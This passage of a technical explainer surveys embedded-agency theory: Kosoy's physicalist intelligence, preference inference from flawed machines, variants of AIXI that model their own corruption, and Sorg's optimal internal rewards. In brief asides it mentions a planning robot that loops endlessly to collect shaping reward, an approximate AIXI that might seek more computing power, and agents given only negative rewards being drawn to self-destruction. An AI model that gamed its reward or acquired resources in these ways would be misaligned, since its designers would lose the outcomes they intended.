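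Kosoy and Appel expected the loss of this property to interfere with learning in some way. Nobody has yet shown how serious that would be, because the theory still has no results about how well a physicalist agent learns, which the 2025 post describes as the theory's biggest gap. Kosoy also thinks the old principle reflects a fact about learning that still holds after the change: an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that one is not.

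### Reading a utility function off a flawed machine

So far, the designer has supplied the utility function and asked how well a machine serves it. One can also start with the machine and ask what its utility function is. This is harder if the machine makes mistakes, because its behaviour reflects both its goal and its faults.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for humans. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ looks for a pair that satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. More observation can't help, since the observer already knows what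 the person would do in every situation.

The greenhouse chip with 4 in its register fits all of these descriptions:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Keep the air at 4 °C | Pursues its goal competently |
| Keep the air at 20 °C | Subtracts 16 from every target |
| Keep the air away from 4 °C | Always does the opposite of what its goal requires |
| None | Follows a fixed table of readings and commands |
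| Issue exactly the commands that the chip issues | Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity cannot reliably decide between the pairs of planner and reward function that fit a policy, as it does between hypotheses in the Solomonoff prior. Applying the planner to the reward function in any such pair computes the policy, and a few short operations then turn the policy into any of three degenerate pairs. The first has a reward that is always zero and a planner that ignores it. The second rewards the person for doing exactly what the policy does, and its planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the signs of the second pair's reward and planner. If these operations take at most $c$ bits in the chosen programming language, each degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.

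Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit the policy, so do $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before doing what $p$ does. Describing this second pair takes only a few more bits.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer has the code "0" and every other answer has a very long code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the results to languages in which the basic operations are short. They also argue, without proving it, that the pair a reasonable person would choose is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Such a pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements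 of what is rational also vary between cultures, and the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about goals or planners that no observation can supply. They infer that people share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

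Kosoy's measure of agency can be read as one such assumption. Kosoy and Appel define the *physicalist intelligence* of a program $G$ by comparing its actual policy, $G^*$, with policies drawn at random from a baseline distribution $\xi$:

$$g(G) := -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) \le L_{\text{pol}}(G^*)\,\big]$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as $G$, then $g$ is 10. The definition takes the loss function as given, but Kosoy has suggested extending it to unknown loss functions. An observer could then look for loss functions that make $g$ large, in effect assuming that a system's goals are whatever it is unusually good at achieving.

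In a simplified version of the greenhouse, suppose the chip holds 4 and the baseline is a thermostat whose target is equally likely to be any of the 256 values the register can hold. The loss is the number of degrees between the air temperature and the goal. We also assume, unrealistically, that the greenhouse can reach all 256 temperatures.

| Goal that the observer considers | Targets that do at least as well as 4 | $g$ |
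|---|---|---|
| Air at 4 °C | 1 | 8 |
| Air at 20 °C | 33 (from 4 to 36) | About 3 |
| Air as far as possible from 4 °C | 256 | 0 |
| No goal (the loss is constant) | 256 | 0 |

The measure therefore gives no support to the chip with no goal or to the chip that does the opposite of what it wants. The goal of issuing exactly the commands the chip issues is harder to exclude. Hardly any random policy issues the same commands, so $g$ is large. One could try to exclude this goal by subtracting the length of the loss function from $g$. If $\xi$ favours short programs and the policy takes 100 bits to describe, $g$ is about 100. A loss function that specifies the policy is also about 100 bits long, so the difference is small.

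This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the assumption about competence comes from the observer, not the data. But it is a poor assumption for faulty hardware. On this measure, the bit flip counts as a preference and the chip's goal is 4 °C, just as it would be for a sound chip whose engineer wanted 4 °C.

Kosoy has asked whether agency and values are purely behavioural or also depend on how a system produces its behaviour. An earlier, Cartesian version of her measure depends only on the policy, while the physicalist version also depends on the source code. She first thought this difference might be minor, since the code only serves to locate the agent, but later judged the physicalist measure to be far from purely behavioural. The agent in her theory also sends commands to a computer and receives the results, so its policy covers something like its conscious thoughts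 as well as its effect on the outside world. An observer who claims to have found such an agent must therefore show that the universe runs the computations the agent supposedly relies on. Two machines with the same outward behaviour could differ in this respect, so evidence from inside a machine might help to identify an agent.

The theorem still applies when the observer has this additional evidence. If we treat the internal commands as further actions and the results as further observations, every reward function again fits the larger policy with some planner. But an observer with a suitable assumption could make good use of the evidence. In the three-register chip, if two registers have flipped to 4 and the third still holds 20, the disagreement suggests a fault, which the observer could never detect from the heater commands alone. The engineer's records would be more direct evidence of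 the intended design, since they specify both the goal and how the chip was meant to pursue it.

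## AIXI as part of the world it predicts

The agents in Kosoy and Appel's theory find themselves by looking for the computations the universe runs. A more conservative approach keeps AIXI's machinery and changes what the agent predicts. Ordinary AIXI predicts its percepts and takes its actions as given. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines the most direct alternative, *joint AIXI*, which also predicts its actions. Researchers had usually assumed such an agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

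### Actions as evidence

AIXI's mixture of environments, $\xi^{AI}(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, gives the probability of the percepts when the agent supplies the actions. Joint AIXI starts instead from Solomonoff's distribution over whole sequences of actions and percepts:

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1 \ldots a_te_t) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(a_1e_1 \ldots a_te_t)$$

Each $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis about the entire sequence, and $w_i$ is its prior weight. To choose an action $a$ after a history $h$, the agent needs the probability of the next percept:

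$$\xi^U(e \mid ha) = \frac{\xi_U(hae)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

Joint AIXI is the policy that maximises expected total reward under $\xi^U$.

In this ratio, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, not only its percepts. Suppose such an agent runs the greenhouse and assigns a 1% chance that its register has flipped from 20 to 4. At 10 °C, it expects a sound chip to turn the heater on 99% of the time and a flipped one to leave it off 99% of the time. If the chip sends "off", the two hypotheses become equally likely. After a second "off", the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a flip. Ordinary AIXI would stay at 1% until its percepts favoured one hypothesis, because it does not treat its own actions as evidence.

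This makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential decision theorist. When it considers sending "off", it treats the command as a sign of a flipped register and lowers its expected reward, in addition to any effect of the cold air. Wyeth and Hutter also show that actions carry information about the world only if the prior allows one short program to produce both. If policy and environment are independent under the prior, with each pair given the weight $2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}$, the mixture's predictions of percepts are the same as AIXI's up to a constant factor.

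The utility function is still the sum of the rewards in the percepts, so the tomatoes matter only if something reports their condition through the reward. A faulty realisation, however, is easy to express as a hypothesis $\nu_i$ in which the action symbols are wrong after some point. But joint AIXI makes little use of such a hypothesis when it plans, because its formula selects the best action at every future step. It can be convinced that its register has flipped and still plan as though it will carry out all its future decisions.

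### What joint AIXI can fail to learn

The negative results concern a simple environment, $\mu^{id}$. The agent sends 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the number it sent. An agent that understands this environment always sends 1.

In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had proved that there is an infinite sequence of bits $\omega$ in which every second bit copies the one before it, but the universal distribution never becomes reliably confident of the copies:

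$$\omega_{2n} = \omega_{2n-1} \text{ for every } n, \quad\text{but}\quad \liminf_{n\to\infty}\, \xi_U(\omega_{2n} \mid \omega_{1:2n-1}) < 1$$

Read the odd bits as actions and the even bits as rewards, and $\omega$ is a possible history of $\mu^{id}$. The probability that $\xi^U$ gives to all the rewards so far is the product of its one-step probabilities. Infinitely many of these lie below some fixed number less than 1, so for this sequence of actions the product shrinks to nothing:

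$$\xi^U(a_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \to 0$$

AIXI's own mixture, by contrast, includes the hypothesis $\mu^{id}$, which gives the copied rewards a probability of 1 whatever the actions are, so $\xi^{AI}(a_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ stays above a fixed positive bound. If $\mu^{id}$ has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, for instance, the bound is about one in a million. So $\xi^U$ does not *dominate* $\xi^{AI}$, meaning that no constant $c > 0$ satisfies $\xi^U \ge c\,\xi^{AI}$ for all histories. This is a loss because a standard proof that a Bayesian mixture learns the truth uses domination. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that $\xi^{AI}$ does not dominate $\xi^U$ either.

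The positive result comes from a small repair. The probabilities that $\xi_U$ assigns to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, and one can rescale them so that they add up to exactly 1:

$$\hat\xi_U(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi_U(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'} \xi_U(x' \mid x_{<t})}$$

With this change, the agent learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary picks the actions. As long as the percepts never stop,

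$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \hat\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) = 1$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. The proof uses another theorem of 2011. Suppose a program that always halts can compute certain bits of a sequence from the bits before them. Then $\hat\xi_U$ learns to predict those bits, however unpredictable the others are. In a deterministic environment, the history so far determines each percept in just this way, so it only remains to write the percepts as bits.

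The copying sequence meets the conditions of the positive theorem, so the weight on the wrong reward becomes negligible compared with the weight on the right one. The original probability therefore stays below 1 only because some of the weight belongs to programs that output the action and then nothing more.

The negative theorem says less about a working agent than it may seem to. No computer can generate the troublesome sequence, and a deployed joint AIXI would choose its own actions. In $\mu^{id}$ its best choice is an endless string of 1s, which is as computable as a sequence can be. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They also leave open whether the rescaled version can learn environments with random events, and a greenhouse where stray particles flip bits at random is one of those. (They mention a third mixture, which updates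 its weights on percepts alone. It dominates both of the others, but commands then no longer move weight from one hypothesis to another.)

### Missing probability and the reward scale

Martin and colleagues interpret the share that belongs to programs that stop as the probability of death. Rescaling removes this share, so a rescaled joint AIXI would need an explicit death state, and its designer would have to choose that state's reward.

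Without rescaling, death always counts as 0, so the agent's choices depend on the scale of the other rewards. Take an agent that knows its environment and has three options. It can play safe and receive 0.6 at every step. It can gamble, with a 20% chance of dying before any reward arrives and an 80% chance of receiving 0.9 at every step. Or it can switch itself off. Now add the same constant to every reward:

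| Constant added | Range of rewards | Safe | Gamble | Switch off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0 | Gamble |
| +1 | 1 to 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | 0 | Safe |
| −1 | −1 to 0 | −0.4 | −0.08 | 0 | Switch off |

The constant adds its full amount to the value of the safe option, 80% of that amount to the value of the gamble, and nothing to the value of switching off. The theorems of Martin and colleagues cover actions that lead to certain death, and the result for the gamble follows from the same formula for value.

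Martin and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity might be useful. If designers give an agent only negative rewards, it has a reason to destroy itself as soon as it is competent enough, which might happen before it improves itself into something dangerous. The designers would not need to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and that a clever agent might get around. Martin and colleagues call the idea tentative, because an agent looking for a way to die is also a hazard, and somebody would have to give it a safe way to do so.

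AIXI's false confidence from surviving can also build up quickly. Suppose AIXI has a 10% chance of dying at each step in its true environment, which starts with eight times the weight of a rescaled copy in which death is impossible. Each step AIXI survives multiplies the ratio of the true environment's weight to the copy's by 0.9, so after 50 steps the true environment has only about 1/24 of the copy's weight.

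Missing probability can represent a chip that burns out, but not one that carries on with the wrong target.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

AIXI's definition determines what it does after any history it could have produced itself, but leaves open what it does after an action it would never have chosen, such as one commanded by a damaged chip. The usual answer is that AIXI updates on what actually happened and continues optimally from there.

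*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear site where the radiation in some rooms can flip its bits and make it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly, and would not learn to avoid them.

Suppose, for illustration, that cleaning outside the room earns a reward of 0.5, cleaning inside earns 0.9, and thrashing about inside earns 0. Radiation turns 60% of the "clean" commands inside the room into "thrash". AIXI's record contains the actions that the robot carried out, so in that record "clean" has always earned 0.9 in the room and "thrash" has always earned 0. AIXI therefore plans to go in and clean, expecting 0.9, but it gets an average of 0.36, which is less than the 0.5 it would have earned outside.

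Even so, Hutter has always maintained in conversations with Wyeth that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. He argued that people used to believe in an immaterial soul, and it did them little practical harm. Wyeth replied that people can watch an electrode in the brain change someone's behaviour and infer that thought is physical, but it was not clear that AIXI could do the same. They eventually traced the disagreement to their definitions, which assumed different rules for what AIXI does after an action it did not choose.

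One of these rules became a variant that Wyeth calls *hardened AIXI*, after the hardening of electronics against radiation. It ignores the record of executed actions. At every step it works out again what it would have chosen at each earlier step, given the percepts:

$$a^*_t := \pi^{AIXI}(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

It then acts as AIXI would after this reconstructed history. In that history, the robot's command in the room is always "clean", which earned 0.9 on 40% of occasions and nothing on the rest. Going in therefore has an expected value of 0.36, and the robot stays outside. It treats the effect of the radiation as a property of the room, where "clean" often fails.

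There is a theorem behind this. Let $f$ give the probability that each chosen action turns into each possible executed action, and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that receives the chosen action and does the corrupting itself. Then

$$V_\mu^{f \circ \pi^{hard}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi^{AIXI}}$$

The left side is the value of hardened AIXI when $f$ corrupts its actions on the way to the environment $\mu$. The right side treats the corruption as part of the environment and is the value of uncorrupted AIXI there. The two are equal because both agents choose the same actions after the same percepts, and $f$ and $\mu$ then turn those choices into new percepts with the same probabilities.

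The answer to the anvil problem is less formal. Before the agent controls anything powerful, engineers interfere with its hardware in harmless ways and let it observe the results. The simplest explanation of those results involves the physics of the hardware, and the same physics predicts that a falling anvil would interfere permanently, perhaps leaving the reward at 0 from then on. This answer depends on engineers choosing the agent's early experiences carefully. Hutter's comparison with humans is also open to doubt, since pain protected people whatever they believed about the soul, and those who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly.

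Hardened AIXI's utility is again a sum of rewards, but the function $f$ can express many faults. If a technician wires the greenhouse heater the wrong way round, $f$ swaps "on" and "off", and hardened AIXI learns to send "off" to turn the heater on. The function can also distinguish the engineer's two programs, although they have the same policy. The three-register chip has a less harmful $f$, so its program has a value of 0.9997, compared with 0.99 for the other. This treats the redundancy as part of the world rather than the design, and the designer has to supply $f$ for each chip.

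The larger weakness is that $f$ acts only between a choice and its execution. The agent must reconstruct its past choices perfectly, but on a real machine the particles hit the same chip that does the reconstructing. Real hardware could also do no more than approximate AIXI's choices. An approximation that improves with more computing power might interpret its earlier, worse choices as corrupted, and conclude that it should acquire more computing power to prevent corruption. Wyeth raised this possibility but could not prove it.

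### Agents that fit inside their own hypotheses

The theorems about joint AIXI let an adversary choose the actions because AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, so nothing guarantees that it can learn to predict itself. A *reflective oracle* removes this obstacle. It is a black box that takes a program, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than that number. To avoid contradictions, the oracle can answer at random when the probability equals the number. If all the hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle, a version of AIXI that uses them is also such a program, and can therefore be one of its own hypotheses.

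*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies this idea to agents that predict themselves. It also introduces an alternative to the oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, and proves that one exists. This is a predictor that its own hypotheses can consult. Each hypothesis is a *universe* $\lambda$, which gives a probability to the agent's next action and to the next percept. The agent updates a mixture $\rho$ of universes on both. If the true universe has some weight in the mixture, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions about itself.

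To choose a policy $\pi$, the agent removes the predictions of its own actions from $\rho$ and puts $\pi$ in their place:

$$\rho^\pi(a_1e_1 \ldots a_te_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\; \rho(e_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

The agent selects the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under $\rho^\pi$. The formula makes sense only if $\rho$ gives every possible history a positive probability. Otherwise it involves the division by zero that Demski and Garrabrant found in evidential decision theory. A wide enough class of universes avoids this problem, and including one universe where everything happens at random is sufficient.

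Because such an agent treats its actions as evidence, it can cooperate with its copies. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the other player is a copy that will make the same choice, and suppose that any other opponent tosses a coin. Cooperating has an expected score of $3p + 1.5(1-p)$ and defecting has an expected score of $p + 3(1-p)$, so the agent cooperates if $p$ is above 3/7. An agent that considers only what its action causes would defect at any $p$.

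The paper also measures how closely an agent's policy resembles something in its environment. Roughly, the similarity is the number of bits saved by describing the two together:

$$S \approx K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda)$$

up to a constant, where the universe $\lambda$ combines the policy $\pi$ with the environment $\nu$. Take a chip with a 100-bit program, in an environment that needs 1,000 bits to describe and contains a second chip from the same batch. Separately the descriptions take 1,100 bits, but together they take about 1,000, since the program has to appear only once. The similarity is about 100 bits. If the second chip has a flipped register, the joint description must also say which bit changed. At a cost of 10 bits, the similarity falls to about 90. A damaged copy therefore still counts as almost the same agent, whereas Kosoy's two-world metric connects a design to its realisations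 only through exact proofs. The approximation is informal, but the paper proves that under any choice of universal machine some policies and environments are as similar as one likes.

The agent's own faults are harder to accommodate. A universe can contain a register that flips and changes the agent's commands, and the agent can learn to predict this. But in the formula for $\rho^\pi$, the policy $\pi$ determines every future action, and the formula has no term for a policy that the world overwrites or the agent rewrites. A greenhouse controller could correctly predict that its register will flip during the winter and still choose a policy as if it would not. The utility function has the same limits as AIXI's because it also adds up discounted rewards from the percepts.

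The paper also describes planners that choose only the next $k$ actions and use the mixture's predictions for everything the agent does afterwards. These planners do account for an expected fault if it comes after those $k$ steps.

### Planning one action at a time

Wyeth takes $k = 1$. The resulting agent, *self-reflective AIXI*, uses a mixture $\xi$ over joint histories, with a reflective oracle behind it, and chooses only its present action:

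$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_{a}\; E_\xi\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i\, r_i \;\Big|\; h\,a\Big]$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the discount on the reward at step $i$. The expectation covers whatever the agent predicts it will do later, including its mistakes. At the door of the radioactive room, the robot now predicts that it will thrash about 60% of the time if it goes in. Entering is worth 0.36, and it stays outside without any special treatment of corrupted actions.

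Wyeth thinks Soares's Heating Up game is a poor objection to AIXI, because an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs would learn that heavy computations produce heat. The objection is stronger if the heat makes the hardware take actions the agent did not intend. AIXI plans its own actions and never predicts them, so it would miss this, but self-reflective AIXI would not.

Wyeth gives conditions under which the agent learns to allow for corruption. The environment, the policy and the corruption function $f$ must all be computable with the oracle, and $f$ must give every action at least some fixed chance. The agent's estimates of each action's value then converge to the true values with the corruption included. The second condition helps a lot because it makes the agent try every action now and then.

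This agent still lets the plants freeze if the heater is wired backwards. It knows that "on" produces warmth, so it selects "on", but the chip sends "off". Wyeth considers this choice fairly reasonable, since a decision theory has to specify which action the agent prefers if it has control. But a designer who scores the agent by its results would penalise it.

A contributor called Diffractor illustrates another drawback of giving up control of later actions. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. An agent that plans all its actions jumps in, because its plan includes the swimming. Self-reflective AIXI has to predict whether it will swim. If it puts the chance at 40%, it stays on the shore and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

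Assuming that each agent has otherwise learned how its world works, the three examples separate the proposals as follows:

| Agent | Radioactive room | Heater wired backwards | Swimming to the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, joint AIXI and the best response under $\rho^\pi$ | Goes in | Keeps sending "on" | Jumps in |
| Hardened AIXI | Stays out | Learns to send "off" | Jumps in |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Stays out | Keeps sending "on" | May stay on the shore |

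Hardened AIXI does best on all three, but it is also the agent that depends most on a perfect calculation.

Wyeth tried to prove that a modest amount of self-trust is enough for near-optimal behaviour. The theorem was that, in a deterministic environment $\psi$, an agent behaves close to optimally if it gives a weight close to 1 to the hypothesis that it lives in $\psi$ and follows $\pi_S$. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take. In the island example, suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it follows $\pi_S$, which stays on the shore. That hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so the agent's prediction of what would happen after a jump depends entirely on the hypotheses that hold the remaining 0.1% of the weight, and these may predict drowning. Wyeth thinks that a special kind of oracle might repair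 the proof but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

The proposal's other limitation, indicated in its title, is that self-reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal with agents whose computing power is limited. Such agents need to know when to stop thinking or use a calculator, which an unlimited agent never has to consider. Wyeth acknowledges the risk of ending up with a "theory of nothing", because every agent inside a universe with limited computing power is limited too. One could study what happens as computing power grows, but the result might depend on whether the agent's computing power grows faster than that of the world around it.

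## Giving a limited agent a different reward from its designer's

Unlike these versions of AIXI, any real machine has limited computing power. A limited agent can do badly at its designer's goal even if it runs its program correctly, and it may do better with a different goal. Suppose a grower wants the greenhouse air at 20 °C, but the thermometer always reads 3 °C too high. A controller with a target of 20 °C keeps the air at 17 °C, so the grower gets the right temperature by setting the target to 23 °C.

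Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning. A reward function usually both expresses what the designer wants and guides the agent. They separate these roles, using the designer's *objective reward* to judge the agent's behaviour and an *internal reward* to guide it. The internal reward may rank outcomes differently from the objective reward, so it can amount to a deliberate reward misspecification.

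### The optimal reward problem

Let $G(R)$ be an agent with internal reward $R$, and let $M$ be its environment. Running the agent in the environment produces a history $h$, and $U_O(h)$ is the objective reward that accumulates over that history. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes the designer's task as

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\; E\big[\,U_O(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big]$$

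where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of internal rewards that the designer is prepared to consider. For each one, the designer works out how the agent would behave, scores that behaviour on the objective, and keeps the reward with the highest score. An internal reward gets no credit for resembling the objective. As in Kosoy's two-world metric, only the results count. Sorg defines $U_O$ on what the agent observes and does, but notes that it could also depend on things the agent cannot observe.

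If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the objective reward, the best internal reward does at least as well as the objective, because the designer can choose the objective. This follows from the definition and doesn't show that any other reward would do better.

No other reward can lead an unlimited agent to a better policy than the objective reward does, because an unlimited agent given the objective reward finds the policy with the highest expected $U_O$ among all possible policies. A limited agent may fail to find that policy, and a different reward may then lead it to a better one than the objective reward does. This is not obvious, since, as Sorg points out, an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others.

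### A robot that looks one move ahead

A small example with invented numbers, not taken from Sorg's work, shows how a different reward can help. A watering robot starts at position 0 on a rail with positions 0 to 5 and moves one position left or right at a time. Moving left at position 0 leaves it where it is. The designer's reward is 1 for reaching a dry flower bed at position 5, which ends the run.

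The robot looks only one move ahead and compares the rewards for its two possible moves. If they are equal, it tosses a coin. At positions 0 to 3, neither move brings a reward, so the robot wanders at random until it reaches position 4, where the reward is one move away. It takes 21 moves on average to get to the bed.

Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 times the position for each arrival at positions 1 to 4. Moving right always brings more reward, so the robot reaches the bed in 5 moves.

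Then an engineer upgrades the robot. It now plans several moves ahead, chooses the plan with the most total reward, slightly prefers earlier rewards to later ones, and makes a new plan after every move. At position 4, going straight to the bed earns a reward of 1. Going back to position 3, returning to 4 and then entering the bed earns about $0.3 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.7$, so the robot goes back. It makes the same calculation each time it returns to position 4, so it never waters the bed.

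| Moves planned ahead | Designer's reward only | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 moves on average | 5 moves |
| 5 or more | 5 moves | Never arrives |

### Experiments with limited foragers

Sorg and colleagues ran four of their five experiments on a simulated bird that looks for worms. In the first two, the bird lives in a three-by-three grid. Walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

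In the first experiment, the bird can see the worm, learns how its world works from experience, and plans $d$ steps ahead. It may need to look as many as 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. With a smaller $d$, it often foresees no reward at all and moves at random, like the robot on its rail. The internal reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R_I(s,a) = \beta_E\,\varphi_E(s) + \beta_c\Big(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\Big)$$

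Here $\varphi_E(s)$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. The second term rewards the bird for doing things it has not done recently, which keeps it searching. Setting $\beta_E = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0$ gives the objective reward.

For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights by simulating the bird, then compared the resulting internal reward with the objective reward over 200,000 steps. At depth 0, the bird acts at random with either reward. At depth 8 or more, the objective reward leads to optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped considerably. At some depths, a bird with the internal reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the objective reward.

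The second experiment removes the limit on planning but hides the worm until the bird is standing on it. The bird's model treats the current observation as a complete description of the world, so the bird, unlike an unlimited agent, keeps no record of the corridors it has already checked.

| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Bird with the objective reward | 0.09 |
| Bird that acts at random | 60 |
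| Bird with the best internal reward | 745 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

With the objective reward, the bird does far worse than chance. Its model predicts food in places where it has found food before, so it gets stuck checking the same place. The best internal reward puts a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something new. Sorg explains that the weight on novelty must be large enough to overcome the model's false predictions of food nearby.

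Two further experiments give the bird a model that is wrong about one part of its world. In the first, the bird cannot tell apart the two squares of a dark room. With the objective reward, it keeps entering and leaving on the same side because it expects to come out on the other side sometimes. In the second, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model cannot represent how the wind depends on the worm's location. The bird tries to push past the fan, although going around would be quicker.

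The internal reward in these experiments includes a penalty for situations in which the bird's recent predictions have been wrong. It also includes a bonus for actions the bird has rarely tried, since otherwise the bird might avoid everything before it had learned a model at all. The results, again in worms per 10,000 steps, were:

| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 138 | 335 |
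| Best internal reward for the dark room | 895 | 782 |
| Best internal reward for the fan | 896 | 806 |
| Best result possible while avoiding the trouble spot | 903 | 826 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other environment as in its own, although the model's errors were different there. The test was small, with two similar grids and the same bird. Sorg and colleagues also tried a standard problem that they had not designed, in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip is high enough. A reward for the height of the tip helped at every level of the agent's precision except the coarsest.

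### Evolution as the designer

Singh, Lewis and Barto originally posed the problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, with evolution as the designer. Singh, Lewis and colleagues develop the account in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The objective is reproductive success, and the internal reward is whatever an animal finds pleasant or unpleasant from birth. The formula is the same, except that it also averages over the environments the animal might live in.

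They tested this on an agent in a 6 by 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats immediately after opening the box. The agent's evolutionary fitness is the number of meals it eats. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent can't increase its fitness during that time.

Singh and colleagues compared 54,000 internal rewards. In this version, the best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise, so opening boxes was worthwhile even without food. The agent spent its early life playing with the boxes, so it already knew the way to them when the food appeared. It also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes. An agent with the best reward based only on meals mostly waited beside one box for it to close again. Some other rewards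 kept both boxes open for even longer, but left the agent too little time to eat.

On this account, curiosity and play can be as basic as hunger. Psychologists call motivation "extrinsic" when it comes from a particular result, such as food, and "intrinsic" when an activity is enjoyable in itself. Singh and colleagues argue that the two differ in degree, because eating and play both only predict evolutionary success, though eating does so more directly.

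They cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it values intermediate things such as food and sex.

### When the limitation changes

A reward that compensates for a limitation can go wrong when the limitation is removed, as with the upgraded watering robot. Similarly, if the grower replaces the greenhouse controller's faulty thermometer but leaves the target at 23 °C, the greenhouse will be 3 °C too warm.

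Fear of snakes may be a natural case. According to Samuelson and Swinkels, as Sorg reports, evolution made people afraid of snakes in general because people are not very good at telling snakes apart and a mistake can be fatal. Many people therefore stay afraid of a particular snake after learning that it is harmless, even though this knowledge removes the limitation in that case.

In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, the best internal reward depends sharply on how long the agent lives. The agent can eat worms, for an objective reward of 0.04 each, or carry a worm to a pond and eat a fish, for an objective reward of 1. Fishing is harder to learn because the agent must carry the worm a long way without eating it. Sorg searched for the best internal reward for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward made the agent eat worms, and from 26,000 steps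 it made the agent fish. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it strongly rewarded worms and punished fish, reversing the designer's ranking. An agent with the reward for 25,000 steps keeps eating worms if it lives longer, and by step 26,000 an agent with the fishing reward has overtaken it.

The best reward also depended on how often the agent took a random action instead of the one it had chosen. Sorg included these random actions to help the agent explore, but they work much like faults, since each one might make the agent eat the worm on its way to the pond. The more random actions the agent took, the longer it had to live before fishing became worthwhile. A reward chosen for an unreliable agent could therefore keep a reliable one eating worms when it should have learned to fish.

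This is consistent with the formula, which defines $R^*$ for one particular agent and environment. A designer who changes the agent has to solve the problem again, but some internal rewards fade without the designer's intervention. The penalty for wrong predictions would become small if the bird got a correct model, because it depends on running averages of the model's errors, which only fluctuate around zero when the model is correct. The bonus for rarely tried actions also fades with experience. The bonus for actions the bird has not taken recently never fades, so it would keep distracting a bird that no longer needed to search.

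*Potential-based shaping* gives more general protection. The added reward depends only on changes in some measure of progress, so a round trip adds nothing in total, apart from the effect of discounting. On the rail, the designer could add 0.1 for each move to the right and subtract 0.1 for each move to the left. Both the original robot and the upgraded one would then go straight to the bed. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal without punishing it for riding away. Shaping prevents this mistake. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding potential-based rewards does not change which policies are optimal.

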